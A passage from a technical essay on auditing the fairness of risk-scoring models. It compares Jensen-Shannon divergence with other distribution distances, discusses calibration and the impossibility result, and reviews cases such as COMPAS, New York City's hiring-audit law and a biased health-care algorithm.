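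They tried two remedies. Raising the strength of the vector penalty from 25 to 60 flattened the predictions at most ages but not at the extremes. Copying records until every combination of age, sex and ethnicity in the training data had at least 30 made the predictions more even, but the error rose from 0.2180 to 0.2333, more than halfway from the unpenalised model's error to that of a constant prediction. Copying also cannot help a combination that has no records in the training data. The validation data included Hispanic men aged 83, an age missing from the training data, and the model still predicted zero risk for them.

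The multi-group JSD weights subgroups by size, so small ones have little influence on it. Targeting the worst-off subgroup does not necessarily solve this. GerryFair, which *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* uses as a baseline, minimises the largest gap between a subgroup and the average, but it multiplies each gap by the subgroup's share of the population. A gap of 30 points for 1% of people then counts as 0.3 points.

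An auditor of a model tuned this way should therefore not rely on the developer's JSD. The auditor can recalculate it on new data with different age cuts and equal-count score bins, and check the selection rates of small subgroups separately.

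## What one number hides: size, direction and place on the scale

The JSD compares the groups' shares in each score bin and does not depend on how far apart the bins are. Suppose a model gives everyone in one group a score of 0.50 and everyone in another group 0.51. With bins 0.01 wide, no bin contains people from both groups, so the JSD is 1 bit, its maximum. It would also be 1 bit if the groups scored 0.10 and 0.90.

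For the same reason, the order of the bins doesn't affect the JSD. In the three-score example from earlier sections, 50%, 30% and 20% of one group have low, medium and high scores, compared with 30%, 30% and 40% of the other. Swapping the labels "low" and "high" would make the riskier group the safer one, but the JSD would still be 0.043 bits. The JSD is also symmetric, so it doesn't show which group scores higher.

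Whether a difference of 0.01 is small depends on how an organisation uses the scores. A lender that sets interest rates in proportion to them would charge the two groups almost the same, while one that refuses everyone above 0.505 would refuse all of one group and nobody in the other. The JSD is 1 bit in both cases, which reflects the disparity in refusals but greatly exaggerates the difference in interest rates.

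### Other measures of the same difference

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, does account for how far apart scores are. It is the smallest total change in scores that would turn one group's distribution into the other's. If low, medium and high scores in the example are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, moving 20% of the first group from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the distributions identical, so the distance is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. For the groups at 0.50 and 0.51 it is 0.01, and for those at 0.10 and 0.90 it is 0.8.

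A second formula gives the same number:

W(P, Q) = ∫ |F_P(s) − F_Q(s)| ds,

where F(s) is the share of a group with a score of s or less. The difference between the two shares is also the gap in selection rates at a threshold of s. For scores from 0 to 1, the Wasserstein distance is therefore the average gap over all thresholds. In the example, the gap is 20 percentage points for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5 and zero elsewhere, which averages 8 points.

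The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest of these gaps instead of the average:

KS(P, Q) = max |F_P(s) − F_Q(s)|.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap in selection rates between two groups that any threshold could produce. Total variation is the largest gap between the proportions of the two groups whose scores fall in any given set, not only above or below a threshold, so it is never smaller.

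The difference in means shows which group scores higher on average. The Wasserstein distance is never smaller than the size of this difference, and the two are equal if the same group has the higher selection rate at every threshold where the rates differ. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) reviews 63 metrics and advises caution with comparisons of mean scores, which usually come without a measure of uncertainty.

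The table shows each measure for two pairs of distributions. The "shifted" pair is the three-score example. In the "spread" pair, the shares are (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), so the second group has a larger share of its people at each end of the scale. The last two columns show the results when the scores are log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of probabilities.

| Measure | Shifted | Spread | Shifted, log-odds | Spread, log-odds |
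|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSD (bits) | 0.043 | 0.073 | 0.043 | 0.073 |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Wasserstein | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Second group's mean minus first group's | 0.08 | 0 | 0.44 | −0.075 |

Which pair is more unequal depends on the measure. The JSD and total variation are higher for the spread pair, while the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and the Wasserstein distance are higher for the shifted pair. They differ because total variation and the JSD ignore the order of the scores. Moving the middle bin of the spread pair to the bottom of the scale would leave both unchanged, but it would double the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to 0.30 and raise the Wasserstein distance to 0.09.

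Becker and colleagues mention a more extreme case in their appendix. One group's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the other group's scores have density 1 + sin(2πkx), which rises and falls around the same level in k regular waves. With fine enough bins, the JSD is 0.128 bits for any k. The Wasserstein distance is 1/(2πk). With ten waves, it is only 0.016, and selection rates differ by at most 3.2 points at any threshold. This pattern could arise if a hospital that mostly treats one group rounds its scores and other hospitals don't.

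### Rescaling the score

Probabilities and log-odds rank people in the same order, so a lender could use either and make the same decisions. The JSD, total variation and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic are also the same on both scales, although for the JSD and total variation, which use bins, the auditor must convert the bin edges along with the scores. Equal-count bins would contain the same people on both scales, but ten equal-width bins would not.

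The Wasserstein distance and the difference in means depend on the scale used for the scores. In the spread pair, the two groups have equal means when the scores are probabilities, but the second group's mean is lower in log-odds. Squaring the probabilities would instead make the second group's mean higher. The sign of the difference in means therefore doesn't always reliably show which group scores higher.

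Becker and colleagues warn that a company could exploit this by compressing the part of the scale where the groups differ and stretching the rest. For example, if the groups' selection rates differ by 30 percentage points at thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4 and are equal elsewhere, the Wasserstein distance is 0.06. Squeezing that range into 0.20 to 0.21 would reduce the distance to 0.003 without changing anyone's rank.

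One solution is a standardised measure that averages the gap in selection rates over everyone, using each person's score in turn as the threshold. Each threshold is therefore weighted by the share of people at that score. In the shifted pair, if the groups are equal in size, 40% of people have a low score, 30% a medium score and 30% a high score. The shares of the two groups above these scores differ by 20, 20 and 0 percentage points, so the weighted average is 14 points. Rescaling the scores does not change this average if their order stays the same.

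For continuous scores, the measure equals the Wasserstein distance between the groups' percentile ranks. The two calculations can differ when scores are tied. In the shifted pair, the rank-based calculation gives 12 points instead of 14, so an auditor should check which formula the software uses.

Standardising replaces scores with ranks, which discards the size of a difference between groups. If everyone in one group scores 0.50 and everyone in another group of equal size scores 0.51, the standardised distance is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the two scores are 0.10 and 0.90.

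Becker and colleagues show direction by splitting the total into two parts, one from thresholds where the first group has the higher selection rate and one from thresholds where the second group does. The whole difference is in one direction for the shifted pair, while the spread pair's Wasserstein distance of 0.06 consists of 0.03 in each direction.

### Results for COMPAS, Adult and German Credit

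Becker and colleagues tested their measures on three datasets, comparing people who had the same outcome. For COMPAS, the standardised distance between black and white defendants was 0.161 among those who did not reoffend and 0.154 among those who did. This means that at a typical threshold, the share of black defendants with a favourable score was about 15 or 16 percentage points lower than that of white defendants. The entire difference was to black defendants' disadvantage. Weighting all thresholds equally gave similar figures, 0.152 and 0.163, probably because COMPAS scores are spread fairly evenly over their ten values.

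The weighting mattered more in the Adult dataset, where models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 and most scores are low. The table shows the distance between men's and women's scores.

| Model | High earners: standardised | Equal weights | Other people: standardised | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with sex as an input | 0.107 | 0.161 | 0.164 | 0.118 |
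| Logistic regression without sex | 0.069 | 0.104 | 0.121 | 0.098 |
| XGBoost with sex | 0.057 | 0.087 | 0.143 | 0.101 |

The logistic regression that used sex showed more disparity among high earners than among other people when the weights were equal, but less when they were standardised. The three models ranked in the same order under both weightings, and nearly all of the difference was to women's disadvantage. But the ROC curves, which show how well the scores separated high earners from others within each sex, suggested an advantage for women, even though women had lower selection rates at every threshold.

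In the German Credit data, removing sex from the inputs lowered the distance among good borrowers from 0.083 to 0.048. Almost all of the original distance (99%) was to women's disadvantage, but most of the remaining distance (93%) was in their favour. Becker and colleagues present this reversal as evidence that splitting the distance by direction is useful. The split is useful in principle, but this reversal may be due to chance, because the remaining distance was not significant (p = 0.32) and the test set had only 300 people. The sex codes in these data are also unreliable.

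### Equal divergences, different decisions

None of the measures so far shows where on the scale two groups differ. Suppose a lender can choose between two models and refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 0.5.

| | 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.5–0.75 | 0.75–1 | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, men | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Model A, women | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Model B, men | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
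| Model B, women | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 60% |

The JSD between men and women is 0.049 bits in both models. Total variation and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic are also the same in both, at 0.2, as are the Wasserstein distance and the difference in means, at 0.05 with everyone at the midpoint of their bin. Yet at the lender's current limit, model A leads to equal refusal rates and model B to a gap of 20 points. If the lender lowered its limit to 0.25, it would refuse 60% of men and 80% of women under model A, and 80% of both under model B.

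An auditor can locate the difference by listing how much each bin adds to the JSD. In model A, all 0.049 bits come from the two bins below 0.5, while in model B they come from the bins on either side of 0.5.

The disadvantaged group can also change with the threshold. In the example from Petersen and colleagues with base rates of two thirds and one third, the threshold determines which group is over-represented among the people selected, relative to its share of those who have the outcome.

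### New York City's test for hiring scores

New York City has a legal test that compares groups at only one point on the scale. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. For tools that produce scores, the auditor must calculate each group's "scoring rate", which the Rules of the City of New York (*§ 5-300 Definitions*) define as the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample. A group's "impact ratio" is its scoring rate divided by that of the highest-scoring group.

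The next section of the rules, *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, requires these calculations for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, but not for age. Its example is a made-up tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". Of 92 men, 54.3% score above the median, compared with 44.7% of 76 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82. The JSD between these two rates is 0.007 bits, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.2). The impact ratio is 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women, although there are only 12 Asian women.

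The rules set no pass mark. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains that the law requires no specific action whatever the results, although anti-discrimination laws still apply. Auditors often borrow the federal "four-fifths rule", which treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of discrimination. That benchmark may lose some of its authority because, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring.

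A tool can pass the median test even if the groups have very different chances of getting a high score. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, consider two groups with normally distributed scores that both average 50, but with different standard deviations. If these are 6 and 14, the selection rates are as follows:

| Employer selects everyone above | Narrow group | Wide group | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
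|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 95% | 76% | 0.80 |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 5% | 24% | 0.20 |

The impact ratio at the median is a perfect 1. The tool would also have passed the test in the city's first draft of the rule, which compared mean scores. But if an employer interviews only people who score above 60, members of the wide group are five times as likely to get an interview. With score bins cut at 40, 50 and 60, the JSD is 0.136 bits, far above any of BRIO's automatic thresholds. The JSD would not show, however, that the narrow group is worse off at high score cutoffs and the wide group at low ones.

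Filippi and colleagues then looked at ten models from a recruitment company, which scored 77,460 candidates from 0 to 100. They applied the four-fifths rule to the median test and to the company's actual threshold of 50, for both gender and ethnicity. In four of the 20 cases, at least one group passed under one and failed under the other.

| Model | Group | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the actual threshold |
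|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| 2 | Asian | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| 3 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| 5 | Two or more ethnicities | 0.879 | 0.775 |

The median test missed a disparity in models 1, 3 and 5, although in model 1 the unrounded ratio at the median was only slightly above 0.80. In model 2, it flagged a disparity that the results at the company's threshold did not support. The ratio of mean scores was above 0.80 in all four of these models.

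Filippi and colleagues propose two measures that cover all thresholds. One is the average impact ratio as the share of candidates rejected rises from 0% to 100%, and the other is the proportion of that range in which the ratio is at least 0.80. For people of two or more ethnicities in model 3, the average is 0.83, which would pass, but the ratio reaches 0.80 over only 65% of the range. The average can therefore hide a disparity at the threshold actually used, and Filippi and colleagues recommend testing that threshold directly if the auditor knows it.

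The result of the median test can depend on how it treats people who score exactly at the median. Eightfold AI's *Our bias audit results, published in full* (2026) covers a tool that rates how well candidates match a job, from 0 to 5 stars in half-star steps. It reports that 62.8% of women and 60.5% of men scored "at or above" the median, and that every group passed with a ratio above 0.80. But the city's rule counts only people above the median, and with just eleven possible ratings, many candidates may score exactly at it. If 10% of women and 20% of men did, for example, the rates under the city's definition would be 52.8% and 40.5%, and the men's ratio would be 0.77, below the four-fifths mark.

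Scoring rates show which group does better. The Eightfold page describes women as scoring higher than men in every ethnic group, but its table gives scoring rates of 62.1% for Asian women and 64.1% for Asian men. A JSD for each pair would not have revealed the mistake, because JSD doesn't show which group scores higher.

Few employers publish these audits. Gerchick (2025) had found 44 reports by November 2024, which covered 116 audits and about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

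### What to report alongside the JSD

Jensen-Shannon divergence ignores the distance between scores, which is an advantage when a score has no natural unit. A step from 3 to 4 on the COMPAS scale may not mean the same increase in risk as a step from 8 to 9, and half a star does not represent a fixed amount of suitability for a job, so a Wasserstein distance of 0.3 stars would be hard to interpret. For predicted probabilities, or for scores that set a price, the unit has a meaning, and an audit that leaves out the Wasserstein distance loses useful information.

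The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic and the standardised distance are also unitless, and unlike the JSD they take the order of the scores into account. They seem better suited to comparing two groups when the main concern is a threshold. The JSD is better for many subgroups, because its multi-group version combines them in one number and shows exactly how much disparity each further split reveals.

A plot can restore most of what any single measure leaves out. The most useful plot has the threshold on the horizontal axis and each group's selection rate on the vertical axis. At any threshold, the model selects the group with the higher curve more often. The largest vertical gap between two curves is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, and the area between them is the Wasserstein distance. Subtracting the area where one group's curve is higher from the area where the other's is higher gives the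 difference in mean scores.

The curves need no score bins, so nobody can hide a disparity by choosing wide ones. They are still subject to sampling error, especially at the ends of the scale, where a small subgroup may have only a few people, so the auditor should add confidence bands. The auditor should also mark any thresholds in use and list the selection rates at those thresholds next to the JSD.

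## What score distributions leave out: outcomes and base rates

Suppose a model gives every loan applicant a predicted default risk of either 0.2 or 0.8. In group A, 50% of people score 0.8, and in group B, 20% do. The JSD is 0.073 bits, which is above all of BRIO's automatic thresholds. Yet the model may not be making any systematic error. If, in both groups, 80% of the people who score 0.8 and 20% of those who score 0.2 default, the scores are calibrated within groups. The groups then have different base rates of default, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50 in group A and 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 in group B.

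### Calibration sets a minimum for the JSD

If two groups have different base rates and scores are calibrated within each group, the JSD between their score distributions cannot be zero. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) shows that when scores are calibrated, the scores of the people at each level add up to the number of those people who have the outcome. Summing over all levels shows that a group's average score equals its base rate. Groups with different base rates therefore have different average scores, so their score distributions must differ.

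Let Δ be the gap between the two base rates. The average scores then also differ by Δ. For scores from 0 to 1, this difference is the average gap in selection rates over all thresholds, so at least one threshold must have a gap of Δ or more. The total variation distance is never smaller than such a gap, and the JSD in nats is at least half the square of the total variation distance. Therefore

JSD in nats ≥ Δ²/2.

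In the example, Δ is 0.18, so the JSD must be at least 0.0162 nats, or 0.023 bits.

The data-processing inequality gives a sharper limit. A biased coin could be tossed for each person, with a chance of heads equal to their score. If the scores are calibrated, the share of heads in each group equals its base rate. The tosses follow the same rule in both groups, so they cannot increase the JSD. The JSD between the scores is therefore at least the JSD between the base rates, treated as yes/no distributions. A perfect predictor, which gives 1 to everyone who will default and 0 to everyone else, reaches this minimum.

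The table shows three models for the same two groups. All of them are calibrated.

| Model | Scores | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 0 or 1 | 0.024 bits |
| The model in the example | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.073 bits |
| Everyone gets their group's base rate | 0.50 in group A, 0.32 in group B | 1 bit |

The model that is least informative about individuals has the highest JSD, so an auditor can't subtract the minimum from a measured JSD and treat the rest as unfairness. Equal base rates do not guarantee a low JSD either. If everyone in one group scores 0.5, while half of another group scores 0 and half scores 1, the scores can be calibrated for both groups with a base rate of 50%, but the JSD is 1 bit. The distributions differ because the scores are much more informative about members of the second group.

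If the JSD between two groups' scores is clearly below the minimum set by their base rates, the scores cannot be calibrated within groups. This check requires narrow score bins, because merging bins can push a calibrated model's JSD below the minimum. For the base rates in ProPublica's COMPAS tables, 51.4% and 39.4%, the minimum is 0.0105 bits. The JSD between black and white defendants' COMPAS scores is roughly six times as high.

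### Identical scores can hide unequal risk

A JSD of zero can also be misleading. Suppose half of each group scores 0.2 and half scores 0.8. In one group, the outcome occurs for 20% of people with the lower score and 80% of those with the higher score, as predicted, but in the other group the rates are 30% and 90%. If a hospital uses the scores to offer extra care, people in the second group have to be sicker to get the same offer. The same error favours that group if a lender uses the scores to refuse loans.

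A commercial algorithm that US health systems use to select patients for extra care came close to this pattern. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients of a large hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for extra care and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

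The average score was at the 52nd percentile for black patients and the 50th for white patients, but black patients had an average of 1.90 active chronic illnesses, compared with 1.20 for white patients. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

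This happened because the algorithm, which did not use race as an input, predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than their health. Its cost predictions were well calibrated. At the median score, for example, care in the following year cost $5,147 for black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But care for black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care and black patients' lower trust in the health system.

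An audit of score distributions would probably have missed the problem. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the algorithm selected about 4.5% of black patients and 2.8% of white patients. The resulting JSD of 0.0014 bits would pass BRIO's strictest automatic threshold. The small difference is also misleading, because it looks like an advantage for black patients. Removing it would have lowered their share of the programme to 11.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues instead replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until the patients of each group at the margin were equally healthy, which raised black patients' share to 46.5%.

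They also used the same method to train new models on the hospital's data, each predicting a different outcome. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. Doctors' judgement corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had drawn them at random from the same score levels.

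*AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) uses this case to argue that an audit should begin before anyone chooses a metric. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to document who chose the model's objective, what the alternatives were and why the recorded outcome is a fair substitute for the real goal, none of which is in the scores.

### The impossibility result

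Calibration also conflicts with equal error rates. Among people who would have repaid, the model in the opening example refuses 20% in group A and 6% in group B at a threshold of 0.5. Among people who would default, it approves 20% in group A and 50% in group B. ProPublica found the same kind of imbalance in COMPAS.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this conflict is almost unavoidable. They consider three conditions:

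- The scores are calibrated within groups.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members without the outcome, and y the average score of those with it. The group's average score is (1 − p)x + py. Calibration makes this equal to p, so

x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p).

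The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, so does p/(1 − p), and the equation can hold for both groups only if y is 1 and x is 0, which would be perfect prediction. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. In the example, the average score for people who default is 0.68 in group A and 0.50 in group B, and for people who repay it is 0.32 in group A and 0.24 in group B.

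The result applies to any way of assigning risk scores, including human judgement. Even nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. An organisation can avoid this constraint by giving up one of the conditions. For instance, a model that gives everybody the same score meets the two conditions on average scores, but is calibrated in both groups only if their base rates are equal.

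Kleinberg and colleagues add that equal average scores across whole groups are incompatible with calibration when base rates differ, which follows from the first step of the proof above. They also describe equal average scores as incompatible with meeting both conditions on averages. Here they overlook models that give people with and without the outcome the same average score, for example by giving everybody the same score.

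### Differences need a causal explanation

The same JSD can have very different causes. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, criticise the common practice of treating any difference between subgroups, including a difference in their predictions, as evidence of unfairness. They describe four simple ways groups can differ and work out how the best possible model would behave in each case. The table is for a model that does not use group membership as an input, and its JSD column follows from their definitions.

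| Type of difference | What differs between the groups | JSD | Calibrated within groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, but people with the same inputs have the same risk | Usually above zero | Yes |
| Outcome shift | The risk of people with the same inputs, but not the inputs | Zero | No |
| Label shift | The base rates, but people with the same outcome have similar inputs | Above zero | No |
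| Presentation shift | The inputs of people with the same outcome, but not the base rates | Usually above zero | No |

Outcome shift is a particular problem for an audit based on the JSD. Both groups have the same distribution of inputs, so they get the same distribution of scores and the JSD is zero, even though the scores are too high for one group and too low for the other. Adding group membership as an input would correct the scores but raise the JSD. Under covariate shift, the JSD can be high even when the model estimates everyone's risk correctly.

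Score distributions alone cannot show which of these cases applies. Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding comparisons that control for a likely cause. Their method reweights the whole population so that, for example, its distribution of inputs matches that of one subgroup. The auditor then compares the model's performance in the reweighted population and in the subgroup. If the performance gap disappears, the difference in inputs explains it.

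A test of this on US census data used two models, one for income and one for public health insurance. The inputs explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups in the income model than in the insurance model, where much of the difference remained. Adding race and ethnicity as an input to the insurance model improved predictions for nearly every group.

The method can miss a bad model, because two groups with the same inputs may get equally poor predictions. Unrepresentative data are a bigger problem. To draw conclusions about all loan applicants from the German Credit data, for instance, an auditor has to make assumptions about how the bank chose its borrowers.

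### Comparing people with the same outcome

An audit can account for outcomes by calculating the JSD twice, once among people who had the outcome and once among people who didn't. If both values are zero, the groups have equal error rates at every threshold. In the opening example, the JSD is 0.073 bits among people who default and 0.033 bits among people who repay. A calibrated model can therefore fail this test too, as the impossibility result suggests.

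In *Creating Fair Models of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk*, Pfohl, Coulet and colleagues (2018) made this comparison with the Wasserstein distance. They used the records of 250,509 Stanford patients aged 40 or over, of whom 3,388 later had a heart attack, a stroke or fatal heart disease. They trained one neural network to predict these events and a second to predict a patient's group from the first network's prediction and the true outcome. Training rewarded the first network for accuracy and penalised it when the second predicted the group correctly.

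The table shows the average distance between pairs of groups before and after this training. AUC is the probability that a random patient who had an event scored higher than a random patient who didn't. It was 0.773 before the training.

| Attribute | Distance among patients with an event | Distance among patients without one | AUC after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.0144 → 0.0026 | 0.0107 → 0.0010 | 0.743 |
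| Race and ethnicity | 0.0264 → 0.0093 | 0.0091 → 0.0011 | 0.742 |
| Age | 0.0363 → 0.0189 | 0.0277 → 0.0016 | 0.694 |

All the distances fell, but error rates did not always become more equal at the threshold doctors use. At that threshold, a predicted risk of 7.5%, the false positive rates of racial and ethnic groups varied more relative to their average after training than before.

The effect on calibration is also unclear. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predictions, fell from 0.0143 to between 0.0136 and 0.0138, which Pfohl and colleagues take as a sign that calibration improved. But only 1.35% of patients had an event, so predicting 1.35% for everyone would give an even lower Brier score, about 0.0133. The Brier score may have fallen only because the risk scores moved closer together, which would also shrink the Wasserstein distance.

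Like an error-rate audit, this comparison needs a lot of data. Only about 244 of the study's 9,018 black patients had an event, and the test set held a tenth of the patients, so it would include around 24 black patients with an event, too few for a reliable distribution. Any bias in the recorded outcome also affects the comparison. For example, if an auditor of the health-care algorithm had compared black and white patients with the same costs, the scores would probably have looked fair.

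### Comparing people who are alike in legitimate factors

An auditor can instead compare people who share legitimate characteristics, as BRIO's subclass checks do. The disparity that remains can be summed up as

conditional JSD = Σ (share of people in stratum) × (multi-group JSD within stratum),

where each stratum contains people with the same legitimate characteristics. This equals the information that a score gives about group membership to someone who already knows those characteristics.

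Matos and colleagues consider conditional statistical parity, the yes/no version of this test, especially relevant in medicine when illnesses or biological differences justify different risk estimates. They say it fits well with EU non-discrimination law, but warn that researchers apply it inconsistently when there are many groups or strata.

The test would probably have exposed the bias in the health-care algorithm. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, black patients had lower costs, so an accurate forecast of cost would give them lower scores. Number of illnesses is a suitable factor to control for because the programme exists to help sick people. Controlling for past spending would have hidden the bias. The auditor therefore has to know the score's purpose before choosing the factors.

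### Ranking across groups

When an organisation uses scores to rank people, an auditor can check whether the ranking is equally accurate for different groups. A common method is to calculate the AUC separately in each group, but this never compares people from different groups. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) proposes a cross-group version, the xAUC, which is the probability that a random person with the outcome from one group scores higher than a random person without the outcome from the other.

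In data from the Framingham heart study, a logistic regression had an AUC of 0.768 for both men and women. But it gave a man with heart disease a higher risk score than a woman without it in 79.5% of pairs, and a woman with heart disease a higher score than a man without it in only 73.7%. The gap was much larger for a model trained on COMPAS data, although that model ranked defendants about equally accurately within each group (AUC 0.737 among black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants). It gave a white defendant who reoffended a higher risk score than a black defendant who did not in only 60.4% of pairs. For black defendants who reoffended and white defendants who did not, the figure was 81.3%.

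Like the JSD, the xAUC responds to base rates. With ties counted as half, the calibrated model in the opening example has an xAUC of 0.87 when the defaulter is from group A and the person who repays is from group B, but 0.65 the other way round. The gap shows which group the ranking errors disadvantage more, but it does not establish that the model's estimate of anyone's risk is wrong.

With k groups, the xAUC and the within-group AUCs together give k² numbers. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) reduce these to one number per group, the gAUC. It covers every pair of people, one with the outcome and one without, in which at least one person belongs to the group. For data that record when an event happened, they propose a similar measure, the gCI, which measures how often the person who had the event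 earlier also had the higher score.

They tested both measures on PREVENT, an equation that predicts the risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, using the records of 166,088 Americans.

| Group | AUC within the group | gAUC | Concordance within the group | gCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.775 |
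| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |

The within-group figures are almost identical, while the new measures separate the groups clearly but in opposite directions. PREVENT ranks Hispanic and Asian patients worse than others by the gAUC but better by the gCI. The measures also conflict for patients with public insurance, whose gAUC is 0.825 and gCI only 0.630. Wang and colleagues describe the two sets of results as related but not identical, which understates the problem for anyone who has to decide which group the equation disadvantages. For now, it seems safer to use these measures to find disparities and then examine the individual xAUC values.

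### Are equal distributions a proper aim?

Equal distributions can require an organisation to treat people of equal risk differently, which is the main argument against them. In the opening example, the lender refuses 50% of group A and 20% of group B. To refuse 35% of each, it would have to approve 30% of group A's applicants with a risk of 0.8 and refuse 19% of group B's applicants with a risk of 0.2. Its error rate would rise from 20% to 29% in both groups.

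Zhao and Gordon prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. A model that selects 35% of a group with a base rate of 50% must be wrong about at least 15% of its members. If two groups have the same selection rate, their error rates must add up to at least the gap between their base rates. If the selection rates differ, the minimum is the base-rate gap minus the gap in selection rates. A version for the Jensen-Shannon distance is much weaker. In the Adult census data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have a high income, so with equal selection rates the two error rates must add up to at least 0.197. The Jensen-Shannon version gives a minimum of only about 0.02.

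In practice, the first steps towards parity can add little error. Zhao and Gordon trained a network on the Adult data with a growing penalty for revealing sex. The gap in selection rates fell from 18.9 percentage points to 3.2, while the overall error rate rose from 15.7% to 16.6%. A penalty ten times as strong reduced the gap only to 2.8 points but raised the error rate to 20.1%.

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues argue for calibration instead in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*. Suppose a treatment's benefit to a patient who would otherwise have a heart attack is nine times its harm to a patient who wouldn't. Treatment is then worthwhile above a risk of 10%, whatever group the patient belongs to. If the scores are calibrated in every group, a single threshold of 0.1 gives each group the best result available from those scores. In their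 2022 study of statin decisions, training methods that aimed for fairness typically brought no group more benefit than ordinary training followed by a suitable threshold.

This argument assumes that the hospital can treat everyone above the threshold and that errors in the recorded outcomes do not differ between groups. Matos and colleagues consider measures that ignore outcomes more appropriate when the outcomes reflect unequal treatment. Suppose 40% of each of two groups reoffend, but the police catch 80% of reoffenders in one group and 50% in the other. The recorded base rates are then 32% and 20%. If a model is calibrated to these records, the JSD between the two groups' scores must be at least 0.014 bits, and that minimum is due entirely to policing. Equal score distributions would be closer to the truth, because the groups reoffend at the same rate.

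But biased outcomes don't by themselves justify requiring equal score distributions. The health-care algorithm also learned from a biased outcome, yet black patients were sicker, so a fair model would have given them higher scores. Whether to require equal distributions depends on what the auditor believes about the true base rates, which recorded data may not be enough to determine.

Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, take a middle position. They imagine one group in which everyone has a 51% chance of reoffending and another in which everyone has a 49% chance. With a threshold of 50%, a perfectly calibrated model labels everyone in the first group high risk and nobody in the second. The JSD between the groups is 1 bit, and their false positive rates are 100% and 0%. Menghani and colleagues argue that a two-point difference in risk cannot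 justify this disparity, although a difference between 99% and 1% could.

Among people who do not have the outcome, their rule allows a gap in false positive rates of up to λ times the gap in average true risk. The user sets λ by weighing the cost of wrong decisions against the cost of inequality between groups. When λ is zero, the rule requires equal false positive rates, and when λ is very high, the rule allows any gap for almost any difference in risk. In the opening example, the false positive rates differ by 14.1 points and the average risks by 8.5, so the model passes only if λ is at least 1.67. The rule makes the value judgement explicit, but the auditor needs a reliable estimate of each person's true risk, which biased outcomes would distort.

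### The special position of age

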